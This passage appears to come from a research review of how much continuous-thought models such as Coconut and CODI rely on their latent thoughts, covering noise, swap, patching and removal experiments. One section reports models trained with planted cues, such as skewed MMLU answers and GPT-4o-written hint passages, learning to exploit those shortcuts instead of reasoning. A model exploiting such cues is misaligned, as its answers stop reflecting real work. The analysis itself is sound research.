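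So the swap supports the weaker claim that Llama 3's thoughts on MMLU contain no information that helps it answer the question. That isn't surprising, because the model learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA and had no training that would teach it to put facts about law or chemistry into them. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) make this point briefly in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, the nearest thing to a published reply. They accept that the thoughts have limited influence, "at least when" the model trains on logic and faces questions about world knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also trained Coconut models on MMLU for their shortcut experiments, but they did the swaps with the ProntoQA models.

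Continuous thoughts can't raise MMLU scores much in any case. Written reasoning scored only 1.9 points higher than Coconut. If Coconut's thoughts contribute nothing, then five steps of proper reasoning add only about two points on these questions, and a model could lose everything its thoughts contain and still score about the same.

In the written condition, the swapped reasoning could easily mislead the model. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a swap could put an argument for option B on a biology question directly under a question about contract law. The Coconut prompt instead told the model to give only the answer, without any reasoning. Even with the wrong written reasoning, the model was right 43.4% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have recovered many answers from the question. One entry for the other models also looks like a mistake.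 Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B have exactly the same accuracy with written reasoning, 75.2%, although Llama 2 is much older and weaker.

The multiple-choice format may hide an effect. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained two Coconut models on the same GSM8K arithmetic problems. One chose between two answers and the other had to write the number. As training went on, replacing all the thoughts with noise changed fewer of the first model's answers and more of the second's. Moving thoughts between questions gave the same trends. Jin and colleagues point out that the models differed in more than the answer format, so the results don't prove that the format was the cause. But they make it risky to generalise from MMLU to tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself.

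### Noise on the tasks the models had learned

Testing a model on the task it trained on gets around the biggest objection to the MMLU swap. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, did this for ProsQA and GSM8K. They waited until the model had finished its thoughts, then added random noise to the latent input before it answered. The noise was more than a hundred times as large as a typical thought, so very little of the original can have survived. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last reasoning token before the answer in models that write out their reasoning. The accuracies, in percent, were:

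| Method and model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 43.6 | 8.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Written reasoning, Llama 3.2 1B | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

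The ProsQA results under noise are strong evidence for the placeholder view. Three of the four models with thoughts lost less than half a point of accuracy, and the fourth still got 89% right. (Cui and colleagues also report 97.8% for that model under noise and don't explain the difference.) These results are consistent with the early-stopping results of Dilgren and Wiegreffe and with *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), in which removing all the thoughts changed at most 1% of ProsQA predictions in any of four models.

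On GSM8K, GPT-2 with Coconut lost almost nine tenths of its accuracy under the same noise. The larger Llama models kept about half of theirs, so they could answer many problems without intact thoughts, but not all. A general claim that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders doesn't fit these results.

The comparison with written reasoning is less informative than it looks. A model that could no longer reason but could still give answers would get about half of ProsQA right by guessing, so a score of zero means that the noise broke the model's output altogether. Some of the losses on GSM8K may have the same cause, since the models never saw inputs of that size in training.

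### Training with a planted shortcut

An unchanged answer may also mean that the model has the same information elsewhere, so interference alone can't show that it took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly by putting them into the training data and checking whether Coconut models had learned them.

The researchers rearranged the MMLU answer options so that C was correct in 75% of the training questions. A model can then do well by choosing C without reading the question. They trained on a tenth of the available questions, tested on a separate set, and report that Coconut exploited the imbalance.

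Their other experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one passage. The answers are open-ended, so the shortcut had to go into the text that comes with the question. GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about the answer to each question, without revealing that it was the answer. For a question whose answer was "violin", the model would see a long passage about violins, which a reader could ignore and a lazy model could use. In the test questions, the planted passage was about the right answer, about a wrong answer, or absent:

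| Training data | Passage about right answer | No passage | Passage about wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planted passages | just over 60% | just over 60% | just over 60% |
| With planted passages | near 100% | 13% | near 0% |

The 13% is perhaps the most striking number. Without the passages, the model could no longer answer most of the ordinary questions that a model trained without them got right, so it had come to depend on the passages rather than just use them when they were available.

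This clearly shows that a Coconut model will learn a shortcut if the training data rewards it, but any other model might too. A passage that always describes the right answer is a nearly perfect cue, and a model that writes out its reasoning could learn to write a few plausible sentences and then name whatever the passage is about. To show that the continuous thoughts are responsible, an experimenter would have to train a second model on written reasoning, with the same planted passages and for the same six epochs. Zhang and colleagues report no shortcut results for such a model in the main text or the appendices, though they mention that training on written reasoning takes about four hours per model, against one hour for Coconut. Viveiros and colleagues nevertheless credit them with showing that Coconut models learn shortcuts more readily than models trained on written reasoning.

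Zhang and colleagues rely instead on comparing epochs. After the first epoch, which contains only written reasoning, 20% of errors came from following the planted passage. From the second epoch on, when training adds the first continuous thought, the share was nearly 100%. They conclude that the thoughts encourage the model to use the shortcut.

However, the model also trains on every planted passage a second time in the second epoch, and that repetition alone may explain the shortcut. The timing also makes it less plausible that the thoughts caused the shortcut, because in the second epoch the curriculum has replaced only the first written step with a thought. A five-step solution still has four steps in words, so a single thought would have had to cause nearly all of the effect.

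### Separating thoughts from extra training

Jin and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a different task. They edited ProsQA problems so that the other answer became correct. For example, changing "every brimpus is a lempus" to "every brimpus is a scrompus" in the problem about Tom the terpus reverses the answer. A program checked that each edit reversed the answer, which left 405 usable pairs from 500 problems. A model that follows the links should change its answer, while one that relies on some other cue may keep its original answer.

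Among the problems that each GPT-2 model had got right before the edit, the model with written reasoning gave the new correct answer 72.5% of the time. The rate was 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the original problems, so that accuracy alone would not have revealed how little it responded to the links. Confusion from edited text doesn't explain Coconut's errors, because late in training it was right on 96.8% of problems after edits that left the answer unchanged. After edits that reversed the answer, it was right on only 20.9%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

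Coconut became less responsive to edits during the curriculum. As the second and third thoughts replaced written steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Longer training could again have explained this drop, so Jin and colleagues held a model at two thoughts for six extra epochs before adding the third. The model followed edits as well as before during the extra epochs, then became much worse at it in the first epoch with a third thought.

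That is better evidence for blaming the training method than anything in the HotpotQA experiment. On ProsQA, replacing written steps with thoughts does seem to make the model less responsive to the facts that determine the answer, but the results don't show which cue it uses instead. The edited graphs may also differ from those in training, though Coconut's good results on harmless edits suggest that this isn't the main problem.

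### Why training might favour easy cues

Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason for such behaviour. A model tends to learn simple cues first, because they reduce its errors quickly. Coconut's training doesn't check the thoughts themselves, so a cue that predicts the answer works as well as correct reasoning. Once the model has found such a cue, training does little to push it towards the harder method.

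They also plotted Coconut's thoughts alongside the embeddings of ordinary tokens in three dimensions and found the thoughts far from them, with or without training on ProntoQA. They describe the thoughts as "chaotic" to the model and take this as further support for the placeholder view. This is weak evidence, because a thought is a last hidden state and need not resemble a token's embedding, and the 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem were still readable.

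Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a formal causal link between the thoughts and the quality of the reasoning. They also say they haven't run experiments on why Coconut relies on shortcuts, so their explanation is "largely speculative".

If the training objective is the problem, a different objective should help. Cui and colleagues later tested two changes to Coconut on ProsQA. One mixes examples from earlier stages into later ones, so that the model keeps training on written steps. The other scores the model in the early stages only on the next step, not on all the remaining text, so that it can't yet learn to predict the final answer directly from the question. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. With both, accuracy was still 93.6% without noise but fell to 4.4% with it.

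As with written reasoning, a score so far below 50% means that noise broke the model's output, so it doesn't show that the thoughts now contain a proper search through the links. But the output clearly now depended on the thoughts. Models with the same architecture can need their thoughts or work without them, depending on how they learned to use them.

Results are more mixed when the thoughts are supervised directly. Cui and colleagues also tested CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of the written tokens it replaces. With noise, its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 98.2% to 60.9% on Llama and from 77.5% to 46.8% on GPT-2, close to guessing. SIM-CoT, which trains the model so that each written step can be reconstructed from a thought, lost only 2.4 points on Llama and 5.0 on GPT-2. So a model can encode the written steps in its thoughts and still answer without them.

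Jin and colleagues tried something similar with Coconut by training each thought to predict the category reached at that step. With this supervision, the finished model followed 30% of edits, up from 10%, and its accuracy on the original problems also improved. It still responded to the links much less than a model that writes out its reasoning does.

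## The view that the thoughts hold results the answer needs

When Cui and colleagues added noise to the thoughts of GPT-2 trained with CODI, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about four fifths, but that may only mean that the noise broke the model. Replacing one number inside a thought with another gives better evidence. Almost all experiments of this kind use CODI and arithmetic.

### Replacing a number in a word problem

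In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, using GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions. To test it, they wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then every member recruits 2 people, and the model must give the team's final size.

$$3 + 5 = 8, \qquad 8 \times 2 = 16, \qquad 8 + 16 = 24$$

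The model feeds a hidden state back six times. Cywiński and colleagues also count the state at the begin marker, which gives seven thoughts. When they decoded the thoughts, they found the 8 in the third and the 16 in the fifth. The final answer did not appear in any of them, presumably because CODI's training text leaves out the last equation. They used the decoding to choose which thoughts to alter.

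They overwrote one thought at a time with an average of the same thought from other problems. For the third and fifth thoughts, accuracy fell noticeably when those problems had different intermediate values from the original problem, but didn't change when they had the same values. The damage therefore came from the wrong number and not from the replacement itself. At the other positions, neither average made any difference, and even random vectors did no harm in the last two.

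The third and fifth thoughts are necessary under this intervention, and the number seems to be the part that the model needs. Cywiński and colleagues then tested whether a different number would lead to a predictable answer by replacing the fifth thought with an average that represented another second value. If the new value is 30, a model that uses it should add it to its own 8 and answer 38. It couldn't have copied that answer from the donor problems, because no problem from this template has a second value of 30 and an answer of 38.

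The model almost never gave the predicted answer without the patch but did so far more often with it, even when the average came from different templates. A random vector had much less effect. The answer therefore depends on the specific content of the thought, which could not happen if the thought were only a placeholder.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted answer still did not appear very often. They call the intervention subtle because it changes one vector while the question still implies the original answer. This explanation is fair, but it also means that the thought is not the model's only source for the number. They observed that the model could partly work out the intermediate values, and even the answer, from the question alone.

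They therefore took the numbers out of the question by averaging the model's internal states, for each template, over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the values, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact problems. Averaged thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values raised accuracy just as much, while those with different values had no effect.

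The thoughts transferred enough information to produce the right answer in a run that had lost the numbers, though only a little over a third as often as normal. Original and averaged thoughts scored equally, which suggests that the two intermediate values account for most of what is useful for the answer.

Cywiński and colleagues also measured how much the thoughts add to accuracy. They trained a single model to answer in three ways: directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. Because all three share the same weights, the comparison is fairer than one with a separate model that never saw any reasoning. The accuracies were:

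| Test set | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The thoughts help with arithmetic, but on GSM8K the model keeps nearly 90% of its accuracy without them. This fits the modest effect of changing one thought. Training the model to answer directly may have strengthened its ability to answer without the thoughts. If so, a standard CODI model might depend on them more.

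The study's main weakness is its narrow set of problems. Every template needs exactly two intermediate values, always in the same order, so the researchers knew where to look for them. The project was also short, and Cywiński and colleagues describe its results as preliminary.

### Alternating between computing and storing

The two numbers were in the third and fifth thoughts, and the thought between them didn't seem to hold either. Sayam Goyal, Brad Peters and colleagues had independently found a similar pattern. In *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), they proposed that CODI carries out an operation on odd-numbered steps and stores the numbers on even-numbered steps. For the team problem, the model would add 3 and 5, store the 8, multiply it by 2, and store the 16.

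The researchers tested a CODI version of GPT-2 Small. To find the stored numbers, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a few features from a large learned set. Interfering with the features that represent numerical information did the most damage at the even steps, where, on this account, the numbers are stored. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd steps, where the computation is supposed to take place.

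Cywiński and colleagues found numbers in the odd thoughts rather than the even ones, but this difference may come only from how they count. They count the state at the begin marker as the first thought, so their third and fifth thoughts would be the second and fourth if the count began one position later. They also saw accuracy rise noticeably after the fifth round of feedback, which fits a computing step there, and they regard the two sets of results as largely consistent.

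The damage at the even steps is evidence that the model needs the numerical features targeted by the intervention. It is more informative than the damage from zeroing a thought, because the intervention leaves much of the vector alone. But worse performance doesn't show that the model would calculate with a different number if given one. The jumps after early stopping are even weaker evidence, because each extra step adds computation as well as content. The alternation may not come from training with continuous thoughts, since Aswal and colleagues found a similar pattern in control models without such training.

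### A task with known intermediate values

People can solve a word problem in more than one way, so a researcher can't always be sure which intermediate results to expect. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided this problem with a task called polynomial iteration. The model receives a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and updates a running value, or state, with each one:

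$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50 (the modulus), so every state lies between 0 and 49. A two-hop problem has three inputs and two updates. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first update gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, the answer. The model can't compute the answer without some equivalent of the 5, which Liang and Pan call the bridge state.

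They trained a small CODI model with three layers and six thoughts on this task alone. They could decode the bridge state from all six thoughts, so they tested which ones the model used. In the corrupted run they doubled one input. Doubling the 9 changes the bridge state from 5 to 9 and the answer from 21 to 37. They then patched in clean hidden states, one position at a time, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back.

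In another experiment, they swapped hidden states between problems with the same last input but different bridge states. They also blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the markers and thoughts, leaving it only one of them at a time. The results were:

| Position | Accuracy recovered by patching | Swaps giving the donor's answer | Accuracy if only this position is readable |
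|---|---|---|---|
| Begin marker | 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First thought | about 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second thought | about 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Fifth thought | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth thought | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Blocking all the thoughts and both markers reduced accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. The model therefore needs to read its thoughts on this task and has no usable direct route for the bridge state.

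The swaps are stronger evidence of transfer than anything in the word problems. It is harder to tell whether they show content-specific dependence, because the two problems share their last input. If the donor's bridge state is 19 and both problems end in 4, a model that uses the 19 will compute 19 × 4 + 1 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 27. But 27 is also the donor's final answer, so the thought might have carried that answer already computed.

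Another of Liang and Pan's experiments makes that unlikely. When they corrupted the last input instead, patching the thoughts recovered no accuracy, while patching the answer position restored it completely. If the thoughts had carried the final answer, patching them should have restored the right answer. The last input evidently reaches the answer position directly, and the model combines it there with the bridge state from the thoughts. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the model calculates with the inserted number.

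The results for the later thoughts look contradictory. The model reached 94% accuracy when it could read only the third thought and 80% when it could read only the fourth, yet patching the later thoughts recovered nothing. Redundancy probably explains this. In a corrupted run, the first two thoughts still hold the wrong bridge state and the answer position can read them too, so correcting a later copy does little.

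Liang and Pan describe the bridge state as constructed in the thoughts, but a probe could already read it at the begin marker after the second layer, and patching that point restored all the lost accuracy. The model had therefore worked out the first step before it fed any hidden state back. For two-hop problems, the thoughts pass on a result that the ordinary layers have already computed. The answer still depends on what the thoughts pass on, which contradicts the placeholder view, but this doesn't show that the recurrence carries out a reasoning step.

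Three-hop problems come closer to showing that. They have two bridge states, and the model needs the first to compute the second. When Liang and Pan corrupted either of the first two inputs, patching the early thoughts recovered much of the accuracy. When they corrupted the third, patching worked best at the end marker. This suggests that the model carries the first bridge state through its thoughts and finishes computing the second as the thoughts end. The last input again goes directly to the answer position. The pattern appeared in most training runs, but in some only the second bridge state could be decoded.

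### Longer problems

If continuous thoughts worked like written steps, a problem with more updates should produce a longer series of intermediate results. Liang and Pan tested problems with up to 31 hops. On problems with four or more hops, they could usually decode only the last bridge state from the thoughts, and sometimes the last two. In a seven-hop problem, for example, the second-to-last state appeared in the earlier thoughts and the last in the later ones, with no sign of the four before them.

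Patching gave similar results. After corrupting an early input, Liang and Pan could still recover some accuracy by patching certain thoughts, but the recovery was generally stronger for inputs near the end. The last input kept its direct route. The answer therefore still depended on the thoughts, but mainly on what they held about the end of the problem. Liang and Pan call this a late-stage bottleneck.

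Adding capacity did not make the model represent more bridge states. On 31-hop problems, it still represented mainly the last one or two when the number of thoughts varied from one to twenty, layers from two to seven, and attention heads from two to eight. A model with twenty thoughts therefore does not necessarily reason in twenty steps.

Changing the training objective had a larger effect. The last bridge state still appeared when Liang and Pan removed CODI's distillation term, but it disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write out its reasoning. On this task, the model seems to learn what to put in its thoughts mainly by learning to write out the steps, even though it never writes them when it uses thoughts.

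### How much of the past the model can forget

Liang and Pan explain the late-stage bottleneck by compressibility, meaning how much earlier information a model can discard and still get the right answer. In modular arithmetic, some updates make different histories indistinguishable. Suppose the next input is 10 and the current state is 3, 8 or 13:

| Current state | New state, modulus 50 | New state, modulus 41 |
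|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 31 |
| 8 | 31 | 40 |
| 13 | 31 | 8 |

When the next input is 10, all three states lead to 31 under modulus 50, so the model doesn't need to track which one it started from. Under modulus 41, each state leads to a different result, so the model has to distinguish them.

The difference depends on $d = \gcd(x, m)$, the largest number that divides both the input $x$ and the modulus $m$. The update sends exactly $d$ old states to each new state it can reach, so it can reach only $m/d$ states. For $x = 10$ and $m = 50$, $d$ is 10 and only five new states are possible. A prime modulus such as 41 shares no factor above 1 with any smaller positive number, so $d$ is always 1 and no update merges states. Every input therefore still affects the answer, however early it comes.

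The inputs for modulus 50 range from 1 to 49, and 29 of these 49 numbers share a factor with 50. A step that merges states is therefore usually close to the end of a long problem. By Liang and Pan's formula, the average number of steps after the last merging one is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{20/49}{29/49} \approx 0.7$$

where $u$ is the probability that a step merges nothing. They argue that the model can therefore get by with a compressed summary of the past and the last few updates. This fits their finding that the last bridge state could no longer be decoded from the thoughts when the modulus was prime.

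They also compared accuracy across moduli, using problems with up to 32 inputs. The merging shares in this table follow from their formula:

| Modulus | Factors | Steps that merge states | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | prime | 0% | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 13% | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 45 | 3 × 3 × 5 | 45% | 100% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 51% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
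| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 59% | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 66% | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

CODI did worst with a prime modulus, as the explanation predicts, but the share of merging steps does not predict how the other moduli rank. CODI scored lower with modulus 46 than with 49, even though 46 has far more merging steps. Nearly all of those steps multiply by an even number, which merges states only in pairs. The result is always odd, so multiplying by another even number merges nothing further, and 23 possible states remain. With modulus 48, repeated merging soon removes almost all the differences between states. CODI's score seems to depend on how much a run of updates erases in total, not how recently some merging took place. That supports the general idea of compressibility, but the average of 0.7 steps makes the problems sound easier to compress than they are.

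Written reasoning stayed accurate for every modulus in the table. (It reached 100% with modulus 41 but fell to 28.7% with 43, which is also prime.) Written steps let the model keep the complete current state at every point, whereas CODI must pass everything through a fixed number of thoughts.

To check that the effect wasn't peculiar to modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a second task from lookup tables. Each table assigns a new state to each of 50 states. The model gets a starting state and a list of tables, drawn from a fixed set of eight, to apply in order. Some tables merge states and others are one-to-one, and Liang and Pan varied the mix.

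On two- and three-hop problems, the model formed the bridge states, and patching the thoughts restored much of the accuracy lost when an early table was corrupted. On seven- and nine-hop problems, only the last bridge state could be decoded when some tables merged states, and none could be decoded when all eight were one-to-one. The transition came at five hops, where models whose tables all merged states still followed every step, models with a mixture kept only the late states, and models with only one-to-one tables showed no trace of the steps.

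The short problems also show a limit of this explanation. With one-to-one tables, the model still showed every step on problems with up to four hops, but in the arithmetic task with modulus 41 it failed to do so even with two. A two-hop problem has hardly any earlier steps to discard, so compressibility can't be the main reason for that failure. Forty possible multipliers may be harder to learn than eight fixed tables. Liang and Pan similarly conclude that the point at which the model stops showing every step depends on how hard the task is for the model and its training budget, and that compressibility shifts that point in either direction.

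### Editing thoughts in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained for narrow tasks. Liang and Pan's model has three layers and does one kind of calculation, and the CODI models in *Scratchpad Thinking* and in the work of Cywiński and colleagues are built on language models that are tiny by current standards. A model that has learned little besides arithmetic may be more likely to store numbers in its thoughts than a general one.

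Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, worked with larger models. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and concluded that the early thoughts are "critical causal hubs" with an outsized influence on the answer. Their interventions had these effects:

| Intervention | Answers changed | Average change in log-probability of the target answer |
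|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer-supporting vector | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Replace all thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Replace written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The deletions show that the thoughts are necessary for about one answer in ten. They don't show that the first thought has a special role, since keeping it prevents only 2 of the 10.7 points. The models could produce the other nine in ten answers without any thoughts. This is less surprising given Hao and colleagues' early results, where Llama 3-8B scored almost as well on GSM8K without reasoning as with Coconut.

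Editing an early thought changed about twice as many answers as removing every thought did. A change of +1.02 in log-probability means the probability of the target answer rose almost threefold. The edits show that an early thought can influence the answer. But an edit that changes more answers than deleting every thought must add an influence the original thought didn't have, so it can't show what that thought contributed.

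The gradient edit has a further problem. The experimenter computes which small change to the vector would make the correct answer more likely and then makes that change, so the edit could raise that answer's probability even if the vector normally carries no reasoning.

Replacing all the thoughts is the closest of these tests to Liang and Pan's swaps, but the result was very different. It changed only 2.5% of answers, while replacing written reasoning changed nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues nevertheless report a successful transfer of plans, because the shift went in the donor's direction in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for written reasoning. But the shifts were very small, and if 48.3% is the share that went towards the donor's answer, it is about what chance would produce. This result fits the placeholder view better than the view that the thoughts hold results the answer needs.

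As further evidence, Chang and colleagues report that editing thoughts can improve accuracy without further training. They tried five kinds of edit. For the first, they trained a linear map to predict the hidden state after a written step from the corresponding thoughts, then moved the final thoughts towards its prediction. They also applied the rotation and the gradient edit to the second thought. The fourth edit moved hidden states closer to token embeddings, and the fifth moved them along a path that normally leads from question to answer.

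Editing the thoughts raised accuracy over the unedited model in all 120 comparisons, across three models, two training methods and four test sets. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest was on GSM8K, where the gradient edit raised Qwen3 8B trained with Coconut from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more correct answers on 1,319 problems. Luck could easily explain one gain of this size, but not a gain in every comparison, even though the comparisons overlap.

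The cause of the gains is less certain. If the gradient edit used the correct answers to the test problems, its results don't measure reasoning. It is also odd that an edit aimed at the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers in one experiment but improved accuracy by less than 2 points in another. The other edits don't obviously use the correct answers, and the linear map's gains of 0.7 to 1.5 points are the most relevant here because that edit moves thoughts towards the content of written steps. However, Chang and colleagues' accuracy tables compare each edit only with no edit, not with a random change of the same size. That control matters because *Latent reasoning sprint 4 PCA analysis on CODI* describes a steering method that did no better than a random vector.

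## The view that influence is a matter of degree

The results so far don't fully support either view. Noise in the thoughts hardly affects answers on ProsQA but makes many answers on GSM8K wrong. Moving thoughts between problems had the expected effect in Liang and Pan's three-layer model but almost no effect in Chang and colleagues' larger ones. Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much the thoughts influence the answer, and where in the vector that influence lies, instead of asking whether a model uses its thoughts.

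Zirui Li, Xuefeng Bai and colleagues asked a similar question about individual steps in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. In the lay summary, they conclude that some thoughts matter much more than others, so hidden reasoning is "not just a uniform stack of extra computation".

### Zeroing one thought at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B, all with six thoughts. They replaced one thought with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and measured how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, this flip rate reached about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, it stayed mostly below 0.1.

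The flip rate also depended on which thought the researchers zeroed, and in several cases it peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and stronger base models had lower flip rates. With CODI on Llama, the researchers also tried the five other replacements, based on averages and noise. The weaker replacements changed fewer answers, but the pattern across the six steps stayed much the same, so at least in that model, the unevenness isn't specific to zeroing.

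The difference between the two tasks is harder to interpret. A slight disturbance can easily change the result of a calculation but may well leave a choice among five options unchanged. The thoughts also contribute little on CommonsenseQA, since the CODI model of Cywiński and colleagues scored as well on it without them.

The lower rates in stronger models may also have a simple explanation. GPT-2 gets most GSM8K problems wrong, and wrong answers are probably less stable than right ones, so any disturbance would change more of them. Li and colleagues combine changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right, so their flip rates don't show whether this explanation is correct.

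When the models were stopped early, the share of CommonsenseQA questions they had answered correctly at least once rose quickly over the first few thoughts and then levelled off. On GSM8K it often kept growing, in several cases up to the sixth thought. A model is unlikely to guess the right number, so the continued rise on GSM8K suggests that the later thoughts help with some problems. The shape of the curve depended more on the base model than on whether it was trained with Coconut or CODI.

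### Effects that skip steps

To trace how a change spreads, Li and colleagues computed the influence $W_{t,s}$ of each thought $t$ on what the model could answer at a later thought $s$. Six thoughts give 15 such pairs. Dividing each influence $W_{t,s}$ by the total gives shares $\bar{W}_{t,s}$ that add up to 1, which the researchers summarise with measures such as these:

$$\text{Locality} = \sum_{s-t=1} \bar{W}_{t,s}, \qquad \text{Span} = \sum_{t<s} (s-t)\,\bar{W}_{t,s}$$

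Locality is the share of influence that falls on the next step, and span is the average distance that influence travels. If all 15 pairs had equal influence, locality would be 5/15, or 0.33, and span would be 2.33 steps.

In models that write out their reasoning, locality on GSM8K was at least 0.6, so each step mainly affected the next one. Continuous thoughts had much lower locality and longer spans, and more of their influence was on the last two steps. In Coconut, an early thought often had its strongest effect on the sixth thought. CODI had fewer of these long-range effects, and its results varied more between base models.

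Li and colleagues conclude that influence often bypasses the steps in between, but their matrix doesn't establish that because it measures total effects. Even in a strict chain, where each thought directly affects only the next, zeroing the first would eventually change the sixth. The effect at the sixth could even be the largest, if the model's answer is more sensitive to changes by then. To demonstrate a bypass, an experimenter would have to change the first thought while holding the middle ones at their original values.

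The same objection applies to written reasoning, where the effects stayed local, so the two kinds of model do differ. But the interventions also differ. Li and colleagues represent a written step by a single hidden state at its last token, so the rest of the sentence remains available after they alter that state. Zeroing a continuous thought removes the whole thought, which might be enough to make the effects last longer.

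### Early preference and late commitment

Li and colleagues also examined when a model settles on an answer. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. They ran each question several times with random sampling, kept the questions that had produced both answers, and estimated the probability of "yes" and "no" at each thought. Their score is the smaller of the two:

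$$\text{SS}(t) = \min\left(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means an even split, and a score near 0 means one answer dominates. The score was low at every step when the researchers measured how likely the model was to output each answer. It was much higher when they used a probe to estimate the probabilities from the thoughts, and it fell clearly only at the last step. They infer that the output can lean towards one answer while the thoughts still hold information about the other. If so, a late thought could matter even after the correct answer is readable.

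However, a high probe score may also mean that a thought holds neither answer. The probe in the appendix is a classifier trained to predict which answer a run ended with. If a thought contains no information about the final answer, the classifier can do no better than give both answers about the same probability, which produces a score near 0.5.

The sampling procedure makes this more plausible. The sampling settings in the paper control the choice of tokens, but Coconut and CODI don't choose any tokens while they compute their thoughts. Unless something else varied between runs, a model that answered a question "yes" once and "no" another time computed exactly the same thoughts both times, so no probe of those thoughts could tell the runs apart.

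### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at once, so that none could make up for another. They trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8K, first on GPT-2 and then on Llama 3.2 1B, and measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
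| CODI, GPT-2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI, Llama | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

(The appendix gives 24.8% instead of 25.6% for CODI on GPT-2.) Coconut on GPT-2 lost only one of its 490 correct answers on ProsQA, but on GSM8K it lost 391 of 471 and gained 21. CODI on GPT-2 lost 297 correct answers on GSM8K and gained 72, so its thoughts sometimes cause it to miss an answer it would otherwise get right. One of the control models that Aswal and colleagues trained, which had a disrupted curriculum, did better on GSM8K without its thoughts.

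Aswal and colleagues' CODI model on Llama, which had no training in answering directly, kept only 53% of its GSM8K accuracy without thoughts. Cywiński and colleagues used the same base model but also trained it to answer directly, and theirs kept nearly 90%. The two models may differ in other ways, but the gap supports the suspicion that this training made the thoughts less necessary.

Aswal and colleagues argue that on ProsQA, thoughts the model doesn't need may still influence its answer. A language model often has several ways to reach the same answer and can fall back on one when another is missing. The team therefore also tested what the thoughts do while they are present.

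### Restoring thoughts in a corrupted run

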